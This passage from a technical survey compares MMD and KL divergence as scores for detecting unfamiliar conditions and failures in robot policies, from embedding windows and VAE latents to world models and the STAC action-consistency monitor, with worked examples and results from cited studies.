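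With several frames, the similarity between frames in the window also varies, which makes MMD differ from an average of the frames' individual densities. For example, a window holding 1, 1 and 1 has a higher average density than a window holding 0, 1 and 2, because 1 is the most typical value in the reference. A density-based monitor would score it as more normal, but its biased squared MMD is 0.16, while that of the window holding 0, 1 and 2 is zero. The window of repeated values resembles the earlier example of an arm hovering beside a lid. Detecting that kind of change is the main reason to accept the delay that a window adds.

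### Windows that are only partly abnormal

The disadvantage of a window is that normal frames dilute abnormal ones. Suppose that a fraction e of the frames comes from an abnormal distribution R and the rest from the familiar distribution P. The window's mean embedding is then (1 − e) times that of P plus e times that of R. Subtracting the mean embedding of P leaves e times the difference between R and P, so the squared distance is

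MMD²(P, window) = e² × MMD²(P, R)

If 10% of the frames in a window are abnormal, the squared MMD is 1% of what it would be if all of them were. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar object produced a squared MMD of 0.60 against a phase-matched reference. With only one abnormal frame in ten, the object would contribute 0.006 on average.

That loss is serious because chance differences between samples do not shrink with e. When the distributions are the same, the typical size of the estimated squared MMD between two samples of n independent points is proportional to 1/n. Detecting a signal 100 times weaker therefore requires about 100 times as many observations in each sample.

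The same formula describes how the squared MMD grows as a window moves into an abnormal stretch. In a window of ten, it averages 4% of its full value after two abnormal frames, 25% after five and 64% after eight. If the alarm threshold were half the full value, the monitor would usually need eight abnormal frames, or 6.4 seconds at one embedding every 0.8 seconds. A shorter window would reduce this delay but give noisier estimates.

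Taking the largest single-frame score in the window avoids dilution, though the largest of ten normal scores is also higher than a typical one. Gretton and colleagues discuss a similar choice in classifying sets of items. A dish of mushrooms is poisonous if it contains one poisonous mushroom, so the average over the dish may be the wrong thing to measure. A half-second collision poses the same problem, whereas a stall affects the whole window and suits MMD better.

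### Embeddings with many dimensions

MMD tests can lose power as dimensions are added, because the true MMD can shrink until it is too small to distinguish from zero. The error in estimating MMD, however, has a bound that does not depend on dimension. Statisticians once widely believed that MMD tests were largely unaffected by the number of dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces part of this belief to a confusion between estimating a distance and testing whether it is zero.

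To study this fairly, they held the KL divergence between the two distributions constant as the number of dimensions grew. In one experiment, both distributions were Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, and their means were one unit apart along a single direction, so each additional dimension added only noise. The power of the test fell as the number of dimensions rose, at every bandwidth they tried. With a bandwidth close to the median rule, their approximation for the squared MMD is 1/(e(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions and e ≈ 2.718. That gives 0.011 for 32 dimensions and 0.00035 for 1,056, the length of the embedding in the operator-takeover study. Chance variation in the estimate also shrinks in this example, but only in proportion to 1/√d, which is slower than the squared MMD shrinks.

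The median rule gave the highest power in that experiment. In another, where the distributions and the kernel both had the more sharply peaked Laplace shape, larger bandwidths gave higher power, and the squared MMD under the median rule shrank exponentially with dimension.

Gretton and colleagues had tested MMD on Gaussian distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions and found that it still performed well. Reddi and colleagues learned by correspondence that the means in that experiment differed in every dimension, so each new dimension supplied more evidence. MMD also succeeded in the tissue comparison, where cancer may well alter many of the 12,600 measurements per sample.

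Both situations can arise in a robot's embeddings. A moved camera may shift hundreds of coordinates at once, and a long embedding then does little harm. A misplaced bowl may shift the embedding along only a few directions, so the remaining coordinates contribute mostly noise. The problem can also be smaller than the embedding's length suggests, because the coordinates are usually correlated and the data may vary in far fewer independent directions.

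As an extreme case, *BLAST* (2025) applied an MMD test to raw images of a street scene that a car enters at the sixteenth frame. The test statistic rose only gradually after the car appeared, which the paper attributes to MMD ignoring structure in the image, such as trees and road markings.

### Kernels trained for power

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere in the space. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, show why this is a drawback, using two distributions that each have nine clusters with the same centres but different shapes. With a single bandwidth, the test needs many samples to detect the difference. Pooled robot embeddings may have a similar structure, with one cluster for each phase of the task, and the unfamiliar object may change only the detail within a cluster.

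Their solution is to pass the data through a neural network and apply a Gaussian kernel to its outputs. Training adjusts the network to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that largely determines the test's power in large samples. The kernel also includes a Gaussian factor on the raw data, which keeps it characteristic even if training goes badly. The tester trains the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest, because using the same data for both would mean retraining the network for every shuffle.

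Here are some of their results at a significance level of 0.05, compared with those of a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they tuned by the same criterion.

| Comparison | Points per test sample | Power, tuned Gaussian kernel | Power, trained deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 200 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 1,000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
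| Old and new test photographs for an image classifier | 1,031 | 0.316 | 0.744 |
| Particle-physics measurements in four dimensions | 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Particle-physics measurements in four dimensions | 5,000 | 0.659 | 0.699 |

The gains are large for images and small or absent for the physics data, which have only four dimensions. Test power depends on the training objective as well as the network. With the same type of kernel, training to maximize power gave an average power of 0.761 over four datasets, compared with 0.597 when the network was trained to classify which sample a point came from.

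This method is difficult to use in a robot monitor because the training needs examples from both distributions. The designer has familiar embeddings but usually none from the unfamiliar conditions the robot will meet, and a window of ten is too small to split between training and testing. The designer could train the kernel on deliberate changes, such as moved cameras and dimmed lights, and then fix it before deployment, but it might be less sensitive than a plain Gaussian kernel to a change the designer did not anticipate. Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection to kernels borrowed from a related task, whose success depends on whether the borrowed features suit the difference being tested.

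### Measuring shift in a VLA

Ruiz and colleagues used MMD in their study of how the VLA Pi0 changes as it learns new tasks. They worked with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which alters the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, sensor noise, robot starting position and instruction wording in those tasks.

They saved a version of the model after it learned each task in a suite and ran each version on every task it had learned, for 55 version-task combinations per suite. For each combination and type of alteration, they computed the unbiased squared MMD between embeddings from the original and altered tasks. They used the multimodal embeddings and a Gaussian kernel with the median rule.

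The robot acted on its own predictions during recording, so the embeddings reflect the states it actually reached. Only about one frame per second was kept, to limit the correlation between frames, with a minimum of 6 and a maximum of 12 per rollout. The maximum also stopped long rollouts from dominating the sample. Most altered tasks had 30 to 50 scenes, enough for a few hundred embeddings, though some had as few as four.

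Each type of alteration thus had a profile of 55 distances per suite. Ruiz and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of alterations. The correlations averaged 0.67, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.77 in the four suites, and none was negative. A version of the model that had an unusually large gap on a task when the camera moved also tended to have a large gap on that task when the lighting or the instruction changed. Ruiz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the gaps depend partly on how training has shaped the model's representations, and not only on the alteration.

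The design alone could produce some of that agreement. All seven distances for a given version and task use the same embeddings from the original task, so anything peculiar about that sample affects all seven. Each comparison also uses its own median bandwidth, which makes the distances harder to compare across tasks.

The study is evidence that MMD can measure shift in a VLA's embeddings offline, when whole sets of rollouts are available. The correlations compare one alteration's distances with another's, not distances with failures. Ruiz and colleagues did not set a threshold, compute p-values or raise alarms. The robot also chose its own actions, so a large distance may be partly a result of failure, because a robot that drops an object then sees things that a successful robot does not.

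### Using MMD while the robot runs

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no monitor that computes MMD on a robot policy's observation embeddings while the robot is working. *EVE* computes MMD during execution, but on the policy's planned actions.

Live monitors that do use observation embeddings tend to score one frame at a time with methods other than MMD. Agia and *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* use the Mahalanobis distance. Römer and colleagues train one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, frozen network on familiar embeddings, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of novelty. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) compares each new embedding with familiar ones by the angle between the vectors, and asks a human expert for guidance when the similarity is too low. These scores are available as soon as a frame arrives, which is probably part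 of their appeal. MMD on a single frame would be just as fast, but it would only be a density estimate.

Statisticians have developed versions of MMD for continuous streams, some of them very fast. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) approximates the kernel with random waves, which turns a mean embedding into a list of averages that is quick to update. The method needs neither stored historical data nor a window length. Like the method of Kalinke and colleagues, it looks for a point at which the later part of the stream differs from the earlier part. A robot's observations change this way whenever it moves from reaching to grasping, so such a detector could raise an alarm during normal work. It could also miss a rollout that is unfamiliar from the first frame, because nothing changes afterwards.

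Methods that keep a reference sample suit the problem better. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) compares incoming data with a stored set. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) describes a procedure by Wei and Xie that compares recent windows of several lengths with blocks of reference data and uses the largest standardised distance. Short windows can detect sudden changes and long ones can detect faint, lasting changes, which reduces dilution.

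*Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) presents a method designed for correlated observations. The method divides the stream into blocks, computes the MMD between each block and the reference, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds up the results from whichever starting point gives the largest total. A small but persistent excess can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single block has an unusually large MMD. But the excess needs enough blocks to accumulate, and the 30 cycles of the box-closing task supply only three blocks of ten.

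## Estimating KL divergence from embeddings

KL divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probability densities. For a distribution P with density p and a distribution Q with density q,

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(p/q) over points drawn from P, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. At 2 nats, a typical point from P has a density about e² ≈ 7.4 times as high under P as under Q. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) describes it as the log-likelihood that a statistician expects to lose by modeling data from P with Q.

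A monitor can estimate KL divergence between a test window and a reference sample, or compute it between an encoder's output for one image and a fixed distribution, and the two uses behave quite differently.

### The two directions

KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so the designer has to choose which sample represents P and which represents Q. KL(window‖reference) averages over the window's embeddings and is large when some of them lie where the reference has low density. KL(reference‖window) averages over the reference embeddings, so it increases when the window leaves out familiar states.

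For example, suppose each embedding belongs to one of five states: four task phases (reach, grasp, carry and place) and an unfamiliar state. The reference gives each phase a probability of 24.75% and the unfamiliar state 1%. Each window gives one state a probability of 96% and each of the others 1%, which keeps the ratios finite.

| Window | KL(window‖reference) | KL(reference‖window) |
|---|---|---|
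| Almost all reaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Almost all in the unfamiliar state | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The unfamiliar state more than triples KL(window‖reference) but raises KL(reference‖window) by only about half, because the reaching window already lacks three of the four phases. KL(window‖reference) is therefore the better choice for a monitor with short windows. Even then, a normal window scores 1.2 nats instead of zero because it covers only one phase, which is also why MMD was above zero for such a window. KL(reference‖window) is more useful for a whole execution, where a missing phase may mean that the robot never reached it.

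### Fitting a Gaussian to each sample

If both distributions are Gaussian, the integral has an exact solution. Let the window have mean m and covariance matrix S, let the reference have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let d be the number of dimensions. Then

KL(window‖reference) = ½ [(m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S) − d + ln(det Σ / det S)]

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. The remaining terms compare the covariances and cancel when these are equal, so the divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension, a mean shift of two standard deviations then gives ½ × 2² = 2 nats. A monitor that assumes equal covariances is therefore a Mahalanobis monitor applied to the window's mean.

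Estimating the window's own spread allows the monitor to detect changes that leave the mean alone. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the window has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula in one dimension becomes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A window with the same mean as the reference but a tenth of its spread has a KL divergence of 1.81 nats, and one with twice the spread has a divergence of 0.81 nats. The divergence can therefore detect an arm that hovers in an ordinary pose. However, a window from a single task phase is also narrower than a reference pooled across phases, so the designer still has to account for task phase.

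Short windows can make the divergence infinite. Ten embeddings span at most nine directions around their mean, so in ten or more dimensions the determinant of S is zero. Ignoring correlations and estimating a separate variance for each dimension keeps the divergence finite but biases it upwards. If the reference set is large enough for its distribution to be known exactly, and the window is ten independent frames from that distribution, the expected score is about 0.11 nats per dimension. In 32 dimensions such a window would average 3.4 nats, more than the 2 nats produced by a two-standard-deviation shift in one dimension. A threshold learned from familiar windows of the same length accounts for this average, but scores still vary around it.

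The embeddings may also not follow a Gaussian distribution. If reaching, grasping, carrying and placing form four separate clusters, a single Gaussian may have its highest density in the empty space between them, and an embedding that resembles no familiar state could then get a low score. A mixture of Gaussians, like the one in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, fits such data better, but the KL divergence between two mixtures has no exact formula, so the monitor would have to approximate it.

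### Estimating without assuming a shape

The simplest way to estimate KL divergence is to divide the embedding space into bins and count the window and reference points in each. The estimate becomes infinite if any bin contains window points but no reference points, because it divides by the reference frequency, which is zero there. Splitting each of 32 dimensions in two gives 4.3 billion bins, nearly all of them empty.

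Kernel density estimates avoid empty bins, but their bell curves blur each distribution, and the effect on the density grows with dimension. For a Gaussian with unit variance, a bandwidth of 0.5 lowers the log density at the centre by 0.11 in one dimension and by 3.6 in 32. Blurring both samples by the same amount cancels part of the error but makes them look more alike than they are. Far from the reference, the bandwidth largely determines the score. A frame in the window that is ten bandwidths from its nearest reference embedding has a log density about 50 nats below the peak of that embedding's kernel, and halving the bandwidth increases the drop to about 200 nats. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* states that histograms and kernel density estimates easily become unstable in high dimensions.

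Nearest-neighbour estimates adapt to the local density instead of using a fixed bandwidth. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analysed the following version for N window points and M reference points:

KL estimate = (d/N) × Σ ln(νᵢ/εᵢ) + ln(M/(N − 1))

Here εᵢ is the distance from window point i to its k-th nearest neighbour in the rest of the window, and νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference. If the reference is sparse around a window point, νᵢ is large and the estimate rises. The last term corrects for the different sample sizes.

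Zhao and Lai proved that for smooth distributions such as Gaussians in d dimensions, the bias shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the size of the smaller sample, which for a robot is the window. At this rate, halving the bias takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about 131,000 times as many in 32. They also proved that no other method can do much better across all distributions of this type. They ran simulations in one to three dimensions. For two uniform distributions, ten times as much data reduced the bias about tenfold in one dimension but only about twofold in three.

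Robot embeddings also violate the estimator's assumptions, in ways that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Consecutive frames are similar, which makes εᵢ too small. If this halves every εᵢ in 32 dimensions, the estimate rises by 32 × ln 2, or about 22 nats, even if nothing unusual is in view. The estimate can also be too low if an embedding has 32 numbers but varies along only 16 directions. A familiar window of ten independent frames compared with 300 reference embeddings would then score around −3.5, although a true KL divergence is never negative.

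One can also estimate the ratio p/q directly, without estimating either density. A common approach trains a classifier to tell window points from reference points and converts its output into a ratio. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) describes a related method that finds the ratio by convex optimisation. It works well in many dimensions, but it estimates a lower bound on the divergence, which can be well below the true value if the permitted functions are too simple. Flexible functions can instead make the estimate too high. In 1,056 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any ten embeddings from almost any other 300, even if all 310 come from the same distribution, and a classifier that does so will produce a huge ratio. Testing the ratio on fresh data would expose the error, but a window of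 ten leaves hardly any data for testing.

### The distance from an encoder's output to its prior

Single-image KL scores usually come from a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution for each latent variable, and its decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn from these distributions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence of the encoder's distributions from a fixed prior, usually a standard normal. With that prior, the divergence for each latent variable is ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a chosen number β.

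Detectors built on this score assume that training has lowered the divergence for familiar images, so a high value should indicate an unfamiliar one. But training never lowers it to zero, because a latent variable whose output always matches the prior carries no information about the image for the decoder to use. Useful latent variables need small standard deviations and means that differ between images. A familiar image with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 in one latent variable scores ½ (1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or 2.31 nats, while an unfamiliar image that the encoder maps to μ = 0 and σ = 1 scores zero.

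Training does not prevent the second case, because it never involves unfamiliar images. If an image has none of the features the encoder usually detects, the encoder might well return a distribution close to the prior. The image would then score as more normal than any familiar one, and no upper threshold could catch it. An alarm for unusually low scores would catch this example but still miss an unfamiliar image that happened to score 2.31.

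### Tests on cars and a small robot in 2021

Several studies from 2021 tested such scores on driving tasks. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) had a neural network steer a car from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They collected 6,000 familiar images with limited rain and brightness, using 4,000 for training and 2,000 for calibration. The test scenes introduced heavier rain, stronger brightness, both, or a new road. When the detector raised an alarm, the simulator's autopilot took over the steering.

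Ramakrishna and colleagues' β-VAE had 30 latent variables, but their detector used only five of them. To choose these, they measured how much each variable's KL score changed between successive images, averaged the changes over each scene, and kept the variables whose averages varied most between scenes with different rain or brightness. The best version reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, of 97.0%. The clearest evidence that the selection helped comes from another network, with β = 1.0 and 30 latent variables, where F1 was 95.8% when the detector used five variables and 85.9% when it used all 30.

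Selecting fewer variables also made the detector fast enough to keep up with new images, which arrived every 77 milliseconds. It took 74 milliseconds per image with five variables and about 400 with 30. The detector still needed an average of 12.6 images, or about a second, to respond to a change, because it accumulated evidence over a window of 20 images. In a small test on real street images, it flagged 65 of 70 images from a scene that lacked either traffic or pedestrians. It missed the first five because the window had not yet filled with unusual images.

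Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, put a detector of the same type on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi. They trained the β-VAE on street scenes and pictures of the empty track. In each of 40 runs, the robot drove towards an obstacle 70 cm away and was meant to stop when the KL score passed the 80th percentile of scores for familiar images. It stopped in time in 35 runs. In the other five, an image exceeded the threshold, but the detector finished processing it too late and the robot hit the obstacle. A typical calculation took about half a second, but each of the last two before a collision took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds.

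The 87.5% success rate is weaker evidence for the score than it appears, because false alarms could account for some of the stops. About 20% of familiar images exceed an 80th-percentile threshold, and the detector processed about seven images per run. If the scores were independent, at least one of seven familiar images would exceed the threshold 79% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because successive images are correlated. Every run had an obstacle, so there is no stopping rate on an empty track for comparison. The experiment tested whether the detector could run on a small computer. It did not test whether the detector could predict a learned policy's errors, because the robot followed its lane with conventional image processing.

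*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) reports much worse results for its own version of the β-VAE detector on two other driving datasets, the simulated Synthia and the real nuScenes. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Synthia, the detector's best AUROC for any type of change was 0.81, and for artificial rain added to the images it was below 0.5. Feng and colleagues also trained this detector and a reconstruction-error detector on one dataset and tested them on the other. Six of the eight resulting AUROCs were around or below 0.5.

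An AUROC below 0.5 means that familiar images tended to score higher than unfamiliar ones. The same thing happens in the example with μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the study did not establish that this effect caused the low AUROC. Choosing latent variables also has a weakness, because a variable that had been among the most informative could drop out of that group when Feng and colleagues retrained the same network on different data.

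Their own detector kept the KL score but encoded optical flow over seven consecutive frames instead of colour images. Optical flow estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames. It discards most of the background, so scenery that differs between cities has less effect on the score. AUROC on Synthia rose to between 0.980 and 0.992, and it fell by at most 0.064 when the training and test data came from different datasets. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the dangerous movements in the simulated scenes, such as a car cutting in, fewer than half of the detector's alarms were correct. The large gain in AUROC from a new input with the same divergence suggests that the choice of input mattered more than the choice of distance.

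### Predicted and updated states in a world model

Unlike a fixed prior, a world model accounts for what should happen next, because it learns to predict how an action will change the robot's state. Many world models represent that state as a distribution over latent variables, which they predict before an observation arrives and update afterwards. The KL divergence between the predicted and updated distributions measures how much the observation changed the estimate. A monitor based on this score needs no separate reference for each task phase. During a grasp, for example, it compares the updated estimate with a prediction for that moment. The monitor may miss a stall, however, because a model can easily predict that a hovering arm will keep hovering.

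The score can also be high when nothing unexpected has happened. In this one-dimensional example, the model predicts a mean of 0, and the observation narrows the standard deviation to 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the prediction | KL(updated‖predicted), updated mean 0 | KL(updated‖predicted), updated mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.71 |

An error of 2 adds two nats to the score when the prediction is confident, but only 0.12 when it is vague. The score for a vague prediction is high even when the predicted mean is exactly right, because the observation has removed so much uncertainty. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore flag the vague prediction whether its mean is right or off by 2.

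*Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (2023) uses the divergence in the opposite direction. It predicts a robot's states several steps ahead, then computes the divergence of the prediction from the distribution updated with the observations. This direction penalises vague predictions more heavily. In the example, a prediction with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 4 would score 29 nats. The distribution over a sequence of predicted states is not Gaussian, so the method must approximate the divergence.

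*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses a model that estimates the latent state from the current image and a memory of earlier steps. At each step, the paper measures the divergence of this estimate from one based on the memory alone, one based on the image alone, and one based on neither. It derives an inequality in which the first two divergences add up to no more than the third. Divergences of 1, 2 and 5 nats would satisfy it. A surprising event that raised the first to 6 would break it, which points to novelty. The limit changes with the model's estimates at each step, so the designer does not have to pick a fixed one. But the derivation assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, and a learned model may not.

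*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distances instead of KL divergence to compare the robot's estimated dynamics and the model's prediction errors with those from reference runs. It sets a separate threshold for each. Prediction errors count for less when the model predicts a wide spread, so uncertainty lowers the score.

### KL divergence compared with MMD

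The two distances grow differently on the small samples from the MMD example. The reference sample is again 0, 1 and 2. The nearest-neighbour estimate uses k = 1, and the Gaussian version uses each sample's mean and variance.

| Window | Unbiased squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | KL, nearest neighbours | KL, fitted Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | −0.31 | −0.29 | 0.125 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.896 | 1.77 | 12.5 |
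| 50, 51, 52 | 0.899 | 4.30 | 1,250 |

Both KL estimates keep rising after MMD levels off, so KL is better for ranking observations that are all far from the reference data. However, the Gaussian estimate of 1,250 nats depends entirely on the assumed shape of the reference distribution's tails, because the density at 50 can't be estimated from three values between 0 and 2 alone.

If two distributions share no points, the true KL divergence between them is infinite, whether they are close together or far apart. Sriperumbudur and colleagues count this in favour of MMD, which still varies with the distance between them. For example, a trivial change that moves all of a robot's embeddings slightly off the familiar set could make the true KL divergence infinite while MMD stayed close to zero. KL estimators give finite values in such cases because they smooth the distributions, fit a shape to them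 or use a limited sample.

KL divergence also dilutes rare abnormal frames less than the squared MMD does. With fitted Gaussians in one dimension, the KL divergence is 50 nats when ten frames are all ten standard deviations from the reference mean. When only one of the ten is that far away and the other nine are normal, it is 3.9 nats, or 8% as much, compared with 1% for the squared MMD. KL is therefore more sensitive both to a brief collision and to a single corrupted camera frame.

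MMD is much easier than KL divergence to estimate from few samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that KL estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. But a small error in the MMD estimate is useful only if the MMD itself is at least as large as the error. In Reddi and colleagues' experiment with a one-unit shift between Gaussians, the true KL divergence is 0.5 nats in any number of dimensions, yet with a window of ten observations in 32 dimensions, a test based on either distance would not reliably detect the shift.

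The difference in computation between MMD and KL depends on which KL score the monitor uses. A nearest-neighbour estimate needs the same comparisons between embeddings as MMD. A Gaussian estimate needs less computation once the designer has inverted the reference covariance, because the monitor no longer needs the individual reference embeddings. A VAE score needs almost no arithmetic after encoding, but the encoder is an extra network that has to process every image, and on the Duckiebot that took long enough to cause collisions.

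## Applying the same distances to the policy's sampled actions

A monitor that uses embeddings may have only ten points in its test window, and consecutive points are nearly identical. A policy that samples its actions can produce dozens or hundreds of independent action chunks for one observation before the robot moves. This is probably why the best-documented robot monitors that use MMD or KL divergence compare actions instead of observations.

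A monitor that compares actions uses the policy's previous plan as its reference sample, so the designer doesn't have to store embeddings or match them by task phase. But the monitor has no record of familiar observations, so it can detect an unfamiliar observation only if that observation makes the policy change its plan.

### How STAC compares consecutive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). STAC is one of two detectors in a monitor called Sentinel. The other is meant to catch failures in which the robot's actions stay consistent. It shows video of the robot to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that answers questions about images. Agia's thesis restates the method and the results.

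In the box-closing task, with 16 planned actions and four executed per cycle, the plans made at time steps 0 and 4 both cover steps 4 to 15. STAC compares them as follows:

1. At step 0, the policy generates a batch of 32 action chunks from the current observation. The robot starts to execute one of them.
2. At step 4, the policy generates another 32 chunks from the new observation.
3. From every chunk, the monitor keeps the 12 actions planned for steps 4 to 15. It drops the open-or-close commands for the grippers, because on-off values make the distances less reliable. Each action then consists of 12 velocities, so each chunk becomes a vector of 144 numbers.
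4. The monitor computes the MMD or the KL divergence between the 32 old vectors and the 32 new ones.
5. It adds the result to a running total for the rollout and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold learned from successful rollouts.

The running total lets the monitor catch a policy that jitters slightly throughout or changes its plan more often than usual, even if no single change is large. But a burst of changes early in a rollout still counts at the end, and a slow rollout accumulates a higher total than a quick one. Because the grippers are left out, a policy that alternates between opening and closing a gripper while the arm's planned path stays the same would get a low score.

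A permutation test could in principle replace the learned threshold, and its p-value would be valid because the chunks within a batch are independent. But the null hypothesis would be that a new observation leaves the plan exactly as it was. A working policy refines its plan all the time, so with hundreds of chunks per batch, the test would detect harmless refinements in ordinary rollouts.

### Batch sizes, directions and bandwidths

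A batch of 32 chunks works for the box task, where most good plans are similar. Agia and colleagues used 256 for pushing the real chair and for PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The robot can solve PushT in many ways, and a small batch poorly represents a distribution with several distinct groups of plans.

To compute KL divergence, the monitor fits a kernel density estimate to each batch. KL(new‖old), which Agia and colleagues call forward KL, is large when the policy plans movements that were improbable one cycle earlier. KL(old‖new), their reverse KL, is large when the policy no longer plans movements that were probable one cycle earlier.

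The bandwidths also depend on the task. For the box, the MMD kernel has a fixed bandwidth of about 0.2 in the units of the actions, which is narrow for vectors of 144 numbers. Two chunks that differ by 0.05 in every number are 0.6 apart, or three bandwidths, so their similarity is only about 0.01. For PushT and the chair, Agia and colleagues used the median rule for MMD and set the density bandwidth from the standard deviation of the sampled actions in the direction in which they vary most.

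Thirty-two chunks are far too few for an accurate density estimate in 144 dimensions. The score can still work because its threshold comes from the same estimator applied to successful rollouts, so the score only has to be higher when the policy fails. The high dimension may also harm MMD less here than it can with embeddings, since a change of plan usually alters many of the 144 numbers together.

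Because MMD levels off as the samples move farther apart, its running total depends mainly on how often the plan changes. KL divergence keeps rising with distance, so a single large jump can push its total over the threshold.

### Results for the box and the chair

For the box, Agia and colleagues learned the thresholds from 50 successful rollouts with familiar boxes, then scored recorded rollouts with familiar and unfamiliar boxes. These 2024 results are averaged over three random seeds.

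| Distance | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate, unfamiliar boxes only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 99% | 6% | 7% | 96% |
| KL(new‖old) | 99% | 11% | 15% | 92% |
| KL(old‖new) | 93% | 4% | 3% | 95% |

An unfamiliar box hardly affected the false-alarm rate with MMD, while the embedding scores in the same experiment flagged every successful rollout that included one. The differences between the three versions of STAC are smaller and may partly be due to chance. On PushT, MMD and KL performed about equally well, so these experiments give little reason to prefer one over the other.

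The alarms did not come especially early. With MMD, detection took an average of 7.2 seconds for familiar boxes and 14.7 seconds for unfamiliar ones, out of the 24 seconds allowed. Both KL versions were within 0.7 seconds of these times. Agia and colleagues describe STAC as a way to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them.

Other scores from the same experiment help explain why STAC worked. The variance of the chunks within one batch detected only 26% of failures, so the change between batches carried information that the spread within one batch did not. A simpler measure of change, the distance from the executed chunk to the most similar chunk in the new batch, detected every failure but raised false alarms in 23% of successes. However, a score based on how well the policy's network could remove noise added to its sampled actions reached 94% accuracy, only two points below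 MMD. STAC had a clearer advantage on PushT, where it was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

For the real chair, Agia and colleagues reported only KL(old‖new). With a threshold learned from ten successful rollouts, it detected eight of ten failures, after 9.8 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The variance score detected six failures, also with one false alarm. These samples are too small to separate the two methods, since the 95% confidence interval for eight detections in ten failures is 44% to 97%.

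STAC's sensitivity also depends on how many actions the robot executes before it plans again. On PushT, the MMD version detected 95% of failures with eight actions per cycle, 78% with four and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues attribute the drop to how little can change within two steps, which leaves consecutive plans nearly identical whether or not the rollout is going well. Very long intervals are also a problem, because consecutive plans overlap less and, in fast-changing surroundings, even good plans will differ. If a policy replans often, a designer could compare each plan with one from several cycles earlier, provided the two still overlap.

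### What a high score means

Agia and colleagues suggest thinking of the policy as having an internal model of how the world will respond to its actions. If the model is accurate, the next observation contains few surprises and the plan hardly changes. In unfamiliar conditions the model may be wrong, and the plan shifts. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of an unfamiliar observation. A good policy will also correctly revise its plan if a person nudges the chair into another position that the demonstrations covered.

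Plans can change even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are good. In the table below, "mostly left" means 99% of the chunks in a batch go left and 1% go right. Two chunks have a similarity of 1 if they take the same route and 0 otherwise.

| Old batch | New batch | Squared MMD | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
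| Evenly split | Evenly split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly split | Mostly left | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Mostly left | Evenly split | 0.48 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Mostly left | Mostly right | 1.92 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

A robot that starts with an even split between routes must eventually commit to one. This is normal, but it raises the score because STAC compares the new batch with the whole old batch, not just with the chunk that the robot executed. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for this, noting that it typically assigns high uncertainty to the moment of decision. If the successful rollouts used to set the threshold include such decisions, the threshold will be high enough to allow for them. The monitor then won't flag equally large changes from other causes either.

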